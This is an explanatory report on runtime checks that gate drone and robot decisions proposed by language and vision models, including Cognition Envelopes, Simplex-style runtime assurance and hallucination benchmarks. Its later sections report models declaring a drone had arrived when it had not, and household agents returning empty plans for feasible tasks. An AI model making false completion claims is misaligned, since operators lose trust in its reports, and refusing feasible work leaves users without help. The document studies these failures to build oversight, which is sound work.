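# Runtime checks on the decisions of language and vision models in drones and robots

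## How language and vision models come to decide for drones and robots

Some drones and robots now use a language model, or a related model that takes in images as well as text, to make some of their decisions. The model interprets sensor data and proposes the machine's next action, such as searching a stretch of trail or keeping further away from a pedestrian while landing. Some of these proposals are wrong. A runtime check is software that examines a proposal before the machine acts on it and can allow it, block it or refer it to a person.

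"Runtime" is the period when a system is operating, after design and testing. Engineers call drones and robots "cyber-physical" systems because their computing and machinery form a loop in which sensors send data to the software and the software drives the motors. A software mistake can therefore cause a collision or waste half an hour of a drone's battery flying over the wrong valley.

### What the models take in and put out

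The models in this report are foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and other people reuse for many tasks. A *language model* takes in text and produces text. It builds the output one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it, without checking the result against the outside world. A *vision-language model* takes in images and text and also produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a photograph. A *vision-language-action model* takes in images and an instruction and produces movement commands for the robot.

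*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how vision-language-action models turn words into movement. RT-2 outputs actions as tokens, the same kind of unit a language model uses to build sentences. The π series keeps a vision-language model as its core and adds a separate network that produces continuous control signals. Such designs don't need to produce a readable plan between receiving an image and moving the robot.

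In another arrangement, which Kim and colleagues describe as common, the language model acts as a planner. The robot has a library of skills that engineers have already built, such as moving to a location or grabbing an object. Given "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen", the model writes a sequence of calls to those skills, and conventional software carries them out. That sequence is a candidate decision, meaning a proposal, and it is convenient to check because it can be read before the robot acts.

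### From camera to motor

*LLM-Land* (Cai, Wu and Zhou, 2025) describes a drone landing system that first shrinks a frame from the forward camera to 384 by 384 pixels. BLIP, a vision-language model, then writes a one-line caption for the frame. The software finds the three most relevant passages in a small onboard library of obstacle types, safe altitudes and safety margins, and adds them to the caption. Adding retrieved reference text to a model's input in this way is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A small language model reads the caption and passages and answers in at most 20 tokens, which fill two fields, one for whether the obstacle can move and one for the lowest altitude the drone may descend to.

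The two values then go to a model predictive controller, a program that repeatedly computes the best next stretch of flight from the drone's equations of motion and a set of forbidden regions. A low-level controller converts the result into thrust and rotation. Cai and colleagues call the language model a supervisory layer because it adjusts the limits within which the controller works and does not control the motors directly.

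A language model that doesn't control the motors directly can still cause failures, because the controller enforces the limits it is given, such as an altitude floor, even when they are wrong. In 50 simulated landings per method, with a human figure wandering near the landing spot, the controller alone landed successfully 34% of the time. Success fell to 6% when the language model was added without the retrieved passages, and rose to 96% when it was added with them. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to 6% to inconsistent and incoherent model output, which disrupted the controller.

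When a model has to choose among tasks, which landing doesn't require, designers give it a list. Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues built a planner called SPINE at the University of Pennsylvania (*Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field*, 2025). On their drone, the model can use four behaviours in any order: go to a point, inspect something, map a region, and explore a region. The autonomy software and the flight controller handle the flying.

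Speed is one reason to leave low-level control to a separate controller. A flight controller corrects a drone's tilt hundreds of times a second, while a large model may need seconds for one answer. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, lists as the technology's first limitation that the models are often too slow and need too much memory for a robot's onboard computer. Running the model on a distant server avoids the memory problem but makes the robot depend on a radio link. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* describes the same trade-off for military drones, whose links an enemy can jam: the most capable models will probably need computing power outside the drone, and models small enough to run onboard can do less.

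Ravichandran and colleagues estimated that loss by giving three models the same eleven short missions to plan. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model running on a server, planned all of them correctly. A 3-billion-parameter model that could run on the drone, and that the team had trained to imitate GPT-4o, planned 72.7% correctly. Without that training, the same small model planned 9.2% correctly. The gaps are wide, but eleven missions are a small sample.

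### Why designers want a model there at all

In September 2024 the surgeon and mountaineer Nicola Ivaldo disappeared on Monviso, in the Italian Alps. *A red pixel in the snow*, a News International article based on a BBC report, describes how he was found. When the search resumed in July 2025, two drones took 2,600 photographs of a face too dangerous for climbers. Image-analysis software flagged a small cluster of pixels because their red colour was unusual against the rock and snow. The rescuers suspected it was a climbing helmet, worked out where to look, and found his body.

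That second step is hard to automate with conventional computer vision. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) explains that most detectors are "closed world", meaning that their developers train them on particular types of object and they cope badly with anything else. Even a correct label doesn't show what the object means for the search. A backpack at a trailhead is a strong clue if the missing person is a hiker who carried one like it, and suggests switching to a search along the trail. If the missing person is a small child, the same backpack is a much weaker clue, although it may mean that an unknown adult is nearby. No programmer can write down in advance what every object would imply in every search. A language model is useful here because it can produce a plausible interpretation of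 a combination that nobody anticipated, but that interpretation may rest on an invented fact or a misread situation.

### The drone that finds a clue

Cleland-Huang's group at the University of Notre Dame has worked on this problem in its drone research for several years, and its search-and-rescue drone is the running example from here on. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. Several small drones search for a missing person, and an automated mission planner gives each one a task. An onboard detector, YOLO-World, scans the video. It is "open-vocabulary", meaning that users can name the objects it should look for in words instead of choosing from a fixed set of categories.

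The *last known point* is the place where someone last saw or located the missing person, and the *elapsed time* is the time since then. Together they limit where the person can be, because someone on foot can cover only so much ground in an hour, and less if a river is in the way. A *named search area* is a piece of terrain compact enough for a drone to search as one task. The software produces these areas by laying a grid over the region and using satellite images and public map data to label each cell with its main terrain, such as trail, lake or forest. It then joins neighbouring cells with the same label into clusters and splits large clusters with a standard grouping algorithm. Each resulting area gets a name such as Trail-10 or Lake-5.

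When the detector finds a possible clue, the system estimates its position and sends a single image frame to the *Clue Analysis Pipeline*. The pipeline has four stages, all running on GPT-4o. Each stage has its own prompt, and all but the first also retrieve written guidance on search practice. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues illustrate the pipeline with a pair of broken glasses.

The **captioner** takes only the image frame and outputs a short structured description of what the object is (a pair of broken glasses), where it is (on a rock) and its condition (cracked lens).

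The **relevance checker** receives the caption and the description of the missing person, an elderly man wearing glasses, an orange sweater, blue plaid pants and gym shoes. It retrieves up to five pieces of guidance, one of which is that a clue is more likely to matter if it closely matches the person's known clothing or belongings. It then grades the clue on a five-step scale from "none" to "very high" and gives a rationale. It grades the glasses "high", and its rationale is that they match the man's description and lay beside a dirt path he may have followed.

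The rationale mentions a path that appears in neither the caption nor the description of the man, as Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues print them. They may have shortened the inputs for publication, or the model may have added the path itself. Either way, the next stage takes the rationale, including the path, as an input.

The **task planner** receives the grade, the rationale and the names of terrain features around the clue. The features are sorted into three groups: the one the clue lay on, those directly adjacent and those within a set distance. The planner retrieves five pieces of planning advice and outputs a list of areas to search in order of priority, which in the example includes Trail-10, Trail-11 and Lake-5. This recommendation of where to search next is the system's candidate decision.

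The **triager**, the last stage, decides how the plan proceeds. It takes in the clue and its relevance, the weather, the state of every drone in the group, the last known point, and the elapsed time (60 minutes in the example). It also uses five pieces of retrieved advice to choose one of three outcomes: the drone that found the clue does the search, the task joins a pool shared by all the drones, or a human operator reviews it. In the example, the glasses task goes to the pool.

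If the task goes to a drone, that drone drops its current job and starts the new one. If it goes to an operator, the drone continues its current job until the operator answers. The pipeline averaged about 12 seconds per clue, which is fast enough for choosing a search area but too slow for avoiding a tree. Before a drone may act on the plan, a separate check compares the proposed area with a map of where the person is likely to be.

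Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tested all this on written search scenarios, not in flight. The group's 2025 design, by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, describes the drones intended to run the system. A computer aboard each drone handles computer vision and mission control and connects to a standard flight controller, while the language model runs on a ground station. The safety envelope sets hard limits on altitude, range and battery reserve that apply regardless of the model's output.

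### Outside the laboratory

Other groups have tested their planners in the field. Ravichandran and colleagues ran SPINE on wheeled robots in an office park and at semi-urban and rural sites, with loosely worded missions that required between two and eight steps of reasoning and up to about a kilometre of driving. The robots completed 12 of 14 missions. Lost communication and drift in the robot's estimate of its position caused the failures, and two of the completed missions needed a person to take over briefly when obstacle detection failed. Most of the problems in these runs were therefore common ones in field robotics. But SPINE also tests each of the language model's plans before execution, for example for whether the robot can reach the places in it, and sends an explanation back to the model when a plan fails a test.

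The same team flew a drone with the small imitation model aboard and gave it four spoken-style instructions. It carried out three correctly at the first attempt. On the other, a request to check for construction in the northern parking lot, the planner confused the northern lot with the southern one. A reachability test would not catch that mistake, because the drone can reach either lot.

According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later along waypoints that a vision-language model, Anthropic's Claude, had chosen from orbital images and slope data. The rover's own navigation system steered around obstacles between waypoints. Before the drives, engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. According to Anthropic's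 own account, *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers needed to make only minor changes. They made one of these because ground-level photographs, which the model had not received, showed sand ripples beside a narrow passage more clearly.

A rover can stand still while people check its route, but a drone has only minutes and sometimes no operator to ask. Lupa.cz's *Český dron, který poslouchá na slovo, uspěl v Německu* describes the 2026 final of a contest run by SPRIND, the German federal agency for breakthrough innovation, in which drones had to work out their tasks from instructions in everyday language and then fly without GPS or a pilot's help. One task was to find an injured person in a red T-shirt and deliver a medical kit. A Czech team performed best. Its drone found the casualty half hidden behind a building but decided not to land because there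 was too little room, according to e15's *Nepotřebuje zkušeného pilota ani GPS*. On its next attempt it landed safely on a nearby roof, where the injured person could not have reached the kit.

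## Hallucination, over-generalisation and context misalignment

The Czech drone landed safely on the roof, but landing there was the wrong decision, and a limit on altitude or speed would not have caught the mistake.

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues name hallucinations, over-generalisations and context misalignments as model errors that lead to wrong decisions, but don't formally define them. In an earlier paper, Cleland-Huang and colleagues name only hallucinations, group the rest as other errors of language models, and don't give formal definitions either. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues do consider a decision flawed when it contradicts the available evidence, violates an operational constraint or has no evidence behind it. This suggests defining the errors by what goes wrong in the decision, so that a slip of wording that doesn't affect the drone's task doesn't count.

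Here, a *hallucination* is a decision based on an invented fact, such as an object that isn't there. An *over-generalisation* is a decision that applies a rule to a case where it doesn't hold. A *context misalignment* is a decision that misreads or ignores the situation, such as who is missing, how long ago they disappeared, or what the task is meant to achieve.

In one of the Notre Dame group's test scenarios, a three-year-old girl is lost in Washington State and a drone finds a pair of red mittens. If the model proposed searching a cabin that appears in no image and on no map, that would be a hallucination. If the mittens lay on a trail and the model proposed following it downhill, that would be an over-generalisation. The group's guidance is to do this when a lost person's belongings turn up on a trail, but Cleland-Huang and colleagues note that young children typically stay near where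 they were last seen. If the girl had been missing for ten minutes and the model proposed searching a meadow an hour's walk away, that would be a context misalignment, even though the meadow is real.

Each error needs a different repair, which helps to tell them apart. The cabin has to be removed from the plan, the trail rule needs an exception for small children, and the meadow proposal has to account for the elapsed time.

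The trail proposal is hard to classify because it fits two of the definitions. Sending a drone down the trail stretches a rule, and it also ignores the context, since the girl's age is part of the situation. Which description is more useful depends on whether the model was given her age. The Notre Dame task planner does not receive the description of the missing person, so it learns her age only if the rationale for the clue's grade mentions it. If the rationale leaves her age out, engineers can fix the problem by passing the description to the planner. If the rationale mentions a three-year-old and the planner still chooses the trail, engineers need to add the exception to the guidance.

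Two failures from the group's own tests are also hard to classify. In one, the pipeline missed the significance of campfire smoke. The smoke was real and a lost hiker may well light a fire, so context misalignment is the nearest fit. Yet Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues suggest fixing this failure with additional guidance, as they would if the model had lacked a rule. In the other, a bird flew in front of a clue and hid much of it, and the pipeline failed to mark the clue as relevant. None of the three categories fits that case, because the information never reached the model.

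### Counting invented objects

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated household robots and defines hallucination precisely enough to count it. Perception software turns the scene into a list of objects, each with its present state and the states it could take. A chair, for example, can be clean, free, grabbed or occupied. A language model receives this list with an instruction and writes a set of goals in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time. Each goal specifies an object's state or a relation between two objects, such as soap inside a washing machine. Other software would turn the goals into movements, so a mistake in the goals carries through to every later step.

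Their definition is:

$$H(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ mentions an object outside } O \text{ or a state outside } S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the instruction together with the scene description, *y* is the model's output, *O* is the set of objects in the scene and *S* is the set of allowed states. An output counts as a hallucination if it includes even one object outside *O* or one state outside *S*. For example, one model hallucinated a state when it gave a chair the goal state "arranged", which wasn't among the chair's possible states.

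To provoke hallucinations, the team made the instruction and the scene disagree in four ways:

- They added an object to the instruction that the scene did not contain, such as a microwave to walk past.
- They removed an object that the task needed.
- They renamed objects in the scene, so that a washing machine became a washer.
- They replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one, so that the instruction might call for a washing machine when the scene held only a table and a plate.

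This produced 2,574 test prompts across two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and the team gave them to 12 models. The table shows some of the VirtualHome results, given as the percentage of objects in the model's output that did not exist in the scene.

| Model | Original prompt | Object added to instruction | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Scene contradicts task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
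| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

When the scene contradicted the task, Llama-3.3-70B rose from 1.5% to 37.6%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.0% to 6.0%. GPT-4o, which the Notre Dame pipeline uses, reached 36.8%. In BEHAVIOR, where most tasks are direct pick-and-place instructions, Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0.0% to 45.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at 0.0%.

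These percentages depend partly on how much a model writes, since listing more real objects lowers the share that are invented. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the missing objects each model mentioned. Gemini 2.0 Flash looks less impressive by that measure. In the contradictory VirtualHome scenes, it mentioned 20.08% of the missing objects, compared with 60.10% for Llama-3.3-70B.

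The team designed these prompts to cause hallucinations, so the high figures don't estimate how often a robot hallucinates in ordinary use. The rates for the original prompts are a better guide, and no model in the table exceeds 2.1% on those. The altered prompts better show what happens when an instruction is out of date or someone has misdescribed the place.

The definition counts some harmless outputs as hallucinations. A plan that refers to a "bucket" when the scene lists a "pail" describes the world correctly, although software that looks up objects by name may fail to find the object. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's highest rate in the table comes from renamed objects. In another case, the instruction warned the robot not to bump into a printer that wasn't in the scene, and the model added a goal of not touching the printer. That counts as a hallucination, even though any plan would meet the goal.

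The definition also assumes that the scene list is correct. This works in a simulator, where the list is complete, but a drone's detector misses things. Correctly mentioning a stream the detector missed would count as a hallucination, while a plan built on a false detection would not. A search planner also has to reason about things nobody has observed, especially where the missing person is. A better test for the drone is whether the evidence supports the claim, which is closer to how Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues describe a flawed decision.

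### Wrong plans without invented objects

A plan can be wrong even if it includes no invented objects. Chakraborty and colleagues instructed models to turn on a washing machine in a scene that had a shower but no washing machine. One output set the goal of turning on the shower. The shower exists and can be on, so *H* is 0, but running it would not wash the laundry and could flood a bathroom. In another scene, the instruction was to pick up and stroke a cat. The output correctly stated that there was no cat and that the goal was impossible, but then set a goal of picking up some clothes.

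When a scene contradicts the task or lacks an object the task needs, the right response is to produce no plan. The following rates are from VirtualHome and cover only outputs that contained no hallucination. When the scene contradicted the task, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined or returned an empty plan in 73.71% of those outputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66.44% and Llama-3.3-70B in 18.99%. When the scene looked roughly right and only a needed object was missing, the rates fell to 20.04%, 5.68% and 7.10%. All three models were less likely to stop when the mismatch was small, and small mismatches are probably more common outside tests.

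The shower is a context misalignment because the plan doesn't serve the purpose of the request. A search drone could make the same mistake if its model had to choose a trail near a clue, found no trail in the list of nearby terrain, and chose a lake. A check that only looked up names would accept that plan, because every name in it would be on the map.

### The blue bicycle

Cleland-Huang and colleagues give an example in which a model misreads the context once and gets it right once. They showed a language model an AI-generated picture of a damaged blue bicycle wedged between rocks. When they asked whether the picture showed any sign of a lost cyclist, the model sensibly answered that the bicycle was a strong sign. They then said that the missing cyclist had been riding a red bike, and asked in two separate queries whether this bicycle was relevant.

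One answer was yes, despite the differences from the bike in the description, because the damage suggested an accident. The other was no, because the bicycle was blue and black, had thinner tyres and lacked the features of a mountain bike. The model noted the colour mismatch in the first answer but gave it too little weight. This is a context misalignment, since a blue bicycle is poor evidence about someone who was riding a red one. It is also an over-generalisation, since the model relied on a rule that a wrecked bicycle is a sign of the missing rider. Although the question did not cover this, a searcher might still want to report the wreck because it could mean that someone else is hurt.

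Both answers refer to a red *mountain* bike, although the question, as Cleland-Huang and colleagues print it, mentions only a red bike. If the printed question is complete, the model invented that detail and gave it as a reason for the correct answer. HEAL's definition would miss this invention because it covers only objects and their states. Chakraborty and colleagues say they did not study invented attributes, counts or spatial relations.

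The contradiction is a separate problem from the error. Language models usually choose each fragment of output partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In their later tests, Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues reduced this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to 0.2. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable, but the model can then repeat the same wrong answer. The bicycle example is a single demonstration and doesn't provide an error rate, but it does show that one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

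### Where the errors come from

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate partly because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a model tuned for high scores will guess. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want to change how the most influential existing benchmarks are scored. They also argue that some errors arise in the first stage of training, because a model that can't distinguish false statements from facts will produce some false ones.

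Human feedback can also encourage models to invent answers. Developers often train models further on people's ratings of their answers, and raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that a plausible invention can then earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. For a robot, returning a complete plan rather than an empty one is the equivalent of answering confidently rather than saying "I don't know".

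In its review of causes, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof covers all inputs taken together, so it doesn't establish how often errors occur on the inputs a drone is likely to meet. It is a reason not to promise zero errors, but error rates could still be low. The review also cites more encouraging evidence that larger models' confidence matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, although choosing where to search is a much more open question.

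Models also hallucinate because they learn from text which things usually go together, and those associations can override what the camera shows. When Chakraborty and colleagues removed both the soap and the washing machine from a laundry scene, models tended to hallucinate the washing machine but not the soap. They attribute this to how often the words appear together in text. They also ran a small trial with three vision-language models, using only the prompts with an added object. Gemma-3-12B mentioned 36.67% of the nonexistent objects when it received the scene as an image, 32.99% when it received the text list, and 24.14% when it received both. The other two models showed the same order, so an image helped mainly as a supplement to text.

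Longer reasoning can make hallucination worse. In VirtualHome scenes that contradicted the task, 36.0% of the objects Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned were invented when it was set to write out intermediate reasoning before answering, compared with 18.4% when that setting was off. Some of the smaller models print their intermediate reasoning, which shows one way they come to invent objects. In one case, the model wrote that no washing machine was on the list, then wrote that the task implied one and included it.

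Models may also lack physical context a person on the scene would take for granted. The Notre Dame task planner does not receive the elapsed time, so nothing in its inputs rules out places the missing person could not have reached yet. In aerial images, a change of viewpoint can alter both how objects look and the frame of reference for directions, according to *Drone-PUR* (2026), a set of tests on drone imagery. If a model mistakes what an object is or where it lies, any inferences based on that mistake become less reliable.

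*VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests how far household agents depend on helpful wording to fill such gaps. It contains 1,303 pairs of instructions in which the second version drops details a person wouldn't need, such as "with the microwave" from an instruction to heat bread. Human annotators had to agree unanimously that the task was the same and still unambiguous. Across six agents, the shorter versions lowered task success by 19.65% in relative terms and raised the share of empty plans by 54.10%. The agents often produced no plan for a possible task, whereas the models in HEAL planned for impossible ones, so training a model simply to decline more often would not solve the problem.

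Unfamiliar conditions make these problems worse. Kim and colleagues link such conditions to hallucination, poor spatial understanding and unreliable uncertainty estimates. *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) reports a simulated test in which a degraded environment caused performance to collapse, although the larger models held up better. The largest model named in the paper's description has only 11 billion parameters, so the result applies most directly to models that might fit on a drone.

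Unfamiliar conditions are also a reason to use a language model. In *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics*, Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati (2024) point out that a robot may never have trained for a particular terrain or kind of weather, and that a language model can estimate its effect. The model over-generalises when its estimate relies on a pattern that doesn't hold in the new conditions. Useful and harmful guesses come from the same process, so preventing all guessing would also remove much of the benefit.

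### What models of 2026 get right and wrong

HEAL's models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much better at completing physical tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on 12 robot benchmarks. The researchers let the model prepare notes from recorded demonstrations and gave it up to ten times the usual number of steps. Under those conditions, it achieved near-perfect scores on several benchmarks and 81.9% on RoboDojo, a set of tabletop manipulation tasks. The extra steps roughly tripled its success on RoboDojo because it could often detect a failed attempt and try again.

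Other comparisons also show rapid gains. On four RoboDojo tasks in *Inspect Robots* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5. Results still vary widely between tasks. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon completed 16 of 20 household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator, and Opus 5.5 completed 9. On 13 tasks from another test, HumanCLAW, Gemini completed 2 and Opus completed 3, all of them navigation tasks. These samples are too small to rank the models.

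The evidence on whether models can choose the right task is less encouraging than the evidence on whether they can complete one. *Plan-Bench* (2026) evaluates high-level planning separately from the movements that carry it out. It tests 28 vision-language models and finds that they are still limited at reasoning and planning, though larger models are more promising.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) comes closest to HEAL in testing whether a model will decline when it should. It uses 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model that Google built for robots, abstained on only 16.5% of them. In examples the researchers reviewed by hand, models strongly resisted instructions about an object that wasn't there but tended to guess when an instruction could refer to more than one thing. This may indicate progress on the error HEAL measured, but the evidence comes from selected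 examples in a different test. Two other results suggest that the problem won't disappear as models grow. Within the GPT-5.4 family, model size had little effect on how often a model abstained, and GPT-5.4 abstained less well when it reasoned for longer.

Drone tests show similar weaknesses. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) covers 160 single-drone runs per model, in which the model had to reach a target and declare that it had done so. Most failures of Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and Qwen3.5-27B involved declaring arrival without meeting the test's conditions. In a real search, such a mistake could lead a team to mark an area as searched too early. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, often failed to declare arrival when it should have. In one run, it was within range of the target from the seventh step but never declared arrival in 83 steps.

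In real flights with the *Fly0* system (2026), about 24% of failures came from ambiguity, such as several similar trees or poles, and another 19% from misread spatial phrases such as "front of the building". The second group resembles SPINE's error of confusing the northern and southern parking lots. *HUGE-Bench* (2026) describes a related failure in π0, a vision-language-action model. When told to circle or land at a landmark, π0 sometimes picked the wrong one and flew a plausible path to it, so a check on the shape of the path would not detect the error.

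Even GPT-6 Astra often struggled to verify whether an action had succeeded or to identify which condition of a task it had not yet met. On eight real robot set-ups, safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in time made it hard to compensate with more attempts. In the researchers' prototype test, where the simulated world keeps running while the model reasons, some observations were out of date before the resulting action began. The model also lost track of changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator door open.

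## What a reasoning boundary is

A *reasoning boundary* is a limit that software applies at runtime to which candidate decisions a machine may execute. The limit may come from evidence, rules, uncertainty or cost. For example, software can't tell from the instruction "search Trail-10" alone whether it is a good decision. It has to compare the instruction with something else, such as a map of where the missing person could have walked.

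Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues call their formal version of this idea a *Cognition Envelope*. It has five parts:

- *d* is the candidate decision.
- *e* is the evidence, which should come from outside the model that proposed the decision.
- *M* is a "semantic model", a separate piece of software that evaluates *d* against *e*.
- *s* is the acceptability signal, the score or set of scores that *M* produces.
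- *G* is the gate, the rule that turns *s* into an outcome.

$$s = M(d, e), \qquad \text{outcome} = G(s)$$

"Semantic" means that *M* evaluates what the decision amounts to in the task, and not how the language model worded it.

In the broken-glasses example, *d* is the proposal to search Trail-10. The evidence *e* includes the place where someone last saw the elderly man, the 60 minutes since then, his profile and the terrain. *M* is a statistical model of how lost people move. It estimates how likely he is to be in each named search area, given how fast people walk on different ground and how strongly features such as trails and shorelines attract them. The signal *s* holds three numbers: how Trail-10 ranks among all the areas, how its score compares with the top area's, and how uncertain the whole map is. *G* compares the first two numbers with thresholds that depend on the third, then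 accepts the plan, rejects it or alerts a human.

Because *M* and *G* are separate, a rescue team that wants more human oversight can change the thresholds without rebuilding the lost-person model.

The evidence is less independent of the language model than the definition suggests. When the language model grades a clue as medium or higher, the software raises the probabilities around that clue, and the gate then uses the updated map to check the language model's own plan. If GPT-4o mistakes a stranger's glasses for the missing man's, a search near the glasses will look better supported than it should. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues list this kind of overlap among their open problems. They claim only that an accepted decision has met the criteria set by the gate's designers, not that it is correct.

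### How it differs from other safeguards

A safety envelope also limits what a drone may do, but it limits physical state and motion. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an AI-controlled aircraft that counts as safe as long as it stays inside a geofence, a boundary in the airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can override the AI if the aircraft leaves the geofence. Neither system needs information about why the aircraft is flying there. In the Notre Dame design, the safety envelope is the outer layer, so it still applies to a plan that passes the evidence check.

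*Runtime assurance* is an established way to enforce such limits on a controller that engineers can't verify. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as a high-performance but unverified controller paired with a simple, verifiable backup. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a NASA paper on drones, set out how the switching works:

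1. An advanced controller flies the drone. It may contain machine learning, and nobody has proved it safe.
2. A monitor samples the drone's state at regular intervals and tests a switching condition.
3. If the condition fails, the monitor gives control to a trusted "reversionary" controller.
4. The reversionary controller keeps the drone safe, for example by braking or turning back. In some designs, the advanced controller regains control once a further condition is met.

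The switch has to happen while the backup still has time to act. In one of Slagel and colleagues' examples, two drones approach each other head-on along the same line, as might happen on parcel deliveries between tall buildings. The backup moves one drone sideways without slowing it. Let *D* be the minimum separation, *V*max the top speed, *A* the sideways acceleration and *τ* the longest time between samples. As the drones approach, the advanced controller may stay in charge only while the gap between them is greater than

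$$D + 2V_{\max}\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right)$$

The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by *D*, and 2*V*max is the fastest rate at which the gap can close. For example, if *D* is 20 metres, the top speed is 10 metres per second, the acceleration is 2.5 metres per second squared and the monitor samples every half second, the backup must take over at 110 metres. If the monitor samples every two seconds, that distance grows to 140 metres.

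Slagel and colleagues used a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the separation holds. The proof relies on the backup, the monitor and limits on how the drones can move. It treats the advanced controller as a black box, so the method suits controllers that nobody can analyse.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes switching from *shielding*, which blocks or alters a single unsafe action and leaves the learned controller in charge. The paper describes both as ways of separating capability from authority, in that the learned controller proposes actions but its power to move the machine depends on the monitor.

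Engineers have applied these methods to drones that take decisions from a language model. *SAGE-LLM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a language-model drone controller with a control barrier function, a mathematical test of whether an action keeps the drone within a safe set of states. *Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs* (Harris, 2025) describes tests by Harris's company, Saif Autonomy, in which a runtime-assurance module worked independently of the controller. In one scenario, a language model directed a search, and the module prevented any breach of the defined restrictions. In another, the module predicted a conflict with other air traffic and steered the drone east, and the drone then completed its mission.

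Harris also drew up requirements from the tests. A language-model controller has to cope when the module denies its command, and the module must not switch control so often that it destabilises the drone. The test results are a company's own, presented on slides that don't give the number of runs. The tests also measured only whether the drone broke a restriction, so a search of the wrong valley would have counted as a success.

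Filters on a chatbot's text do a different kind of check. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes tools such as Meta's Llama Guard, which sorts prompts and answers into categories like hate speech and self-harm, then blocks or flags them. "Search Lake-5" would pass because the words are harmless. Other tools force a model's output into a fixed format, which could ensure that a plan always has a readable list of areas but not that the areas are worth searching.

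Some text-filtering tools, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, let developers add their own checks, including hallucination detectors. A check that compared each proposed search area with a probability map would effectively be a Cognition Envelope. Text filters therefore differ from Cognition Envelopes mainly in what they compare the model's output with.

### Four test cases

Suppose a drone finds a glove ten minutes after the last sighting, and the model proposes searching woods two kilometres away on the far side of a river. The flight is physically safe, so the safety envelope allows it and a monitor of the flight controls would not switch controllers. The lost-person model assigns the woods almost no probability, so the gate should stop the plan. That decision depends on the evidence, and would be wrong if the last sighting was a mistake or if someone gave the missing person a lift.

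In another search, the most probable area is a trail that runs through the restricted airspace of a small airport. A check that uses only the probability map would accept a plan to search the trail, and the safety envelope would have to keep the drone outside the geofence, whatever the reason for crossing it. The two kinds of check can overlap, because Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues also want a Cognition Envelope to catch plans that violate operational constraints. A designer could add the geofence to the Cognition Envelope's evidence so that it rejects the plan before the drone sets off, while there is still time to choose a part of the trail outside the fence. The safety envelope would still need its own check, since wind or a position error can take a drone across the fence even when its plan stays outside.

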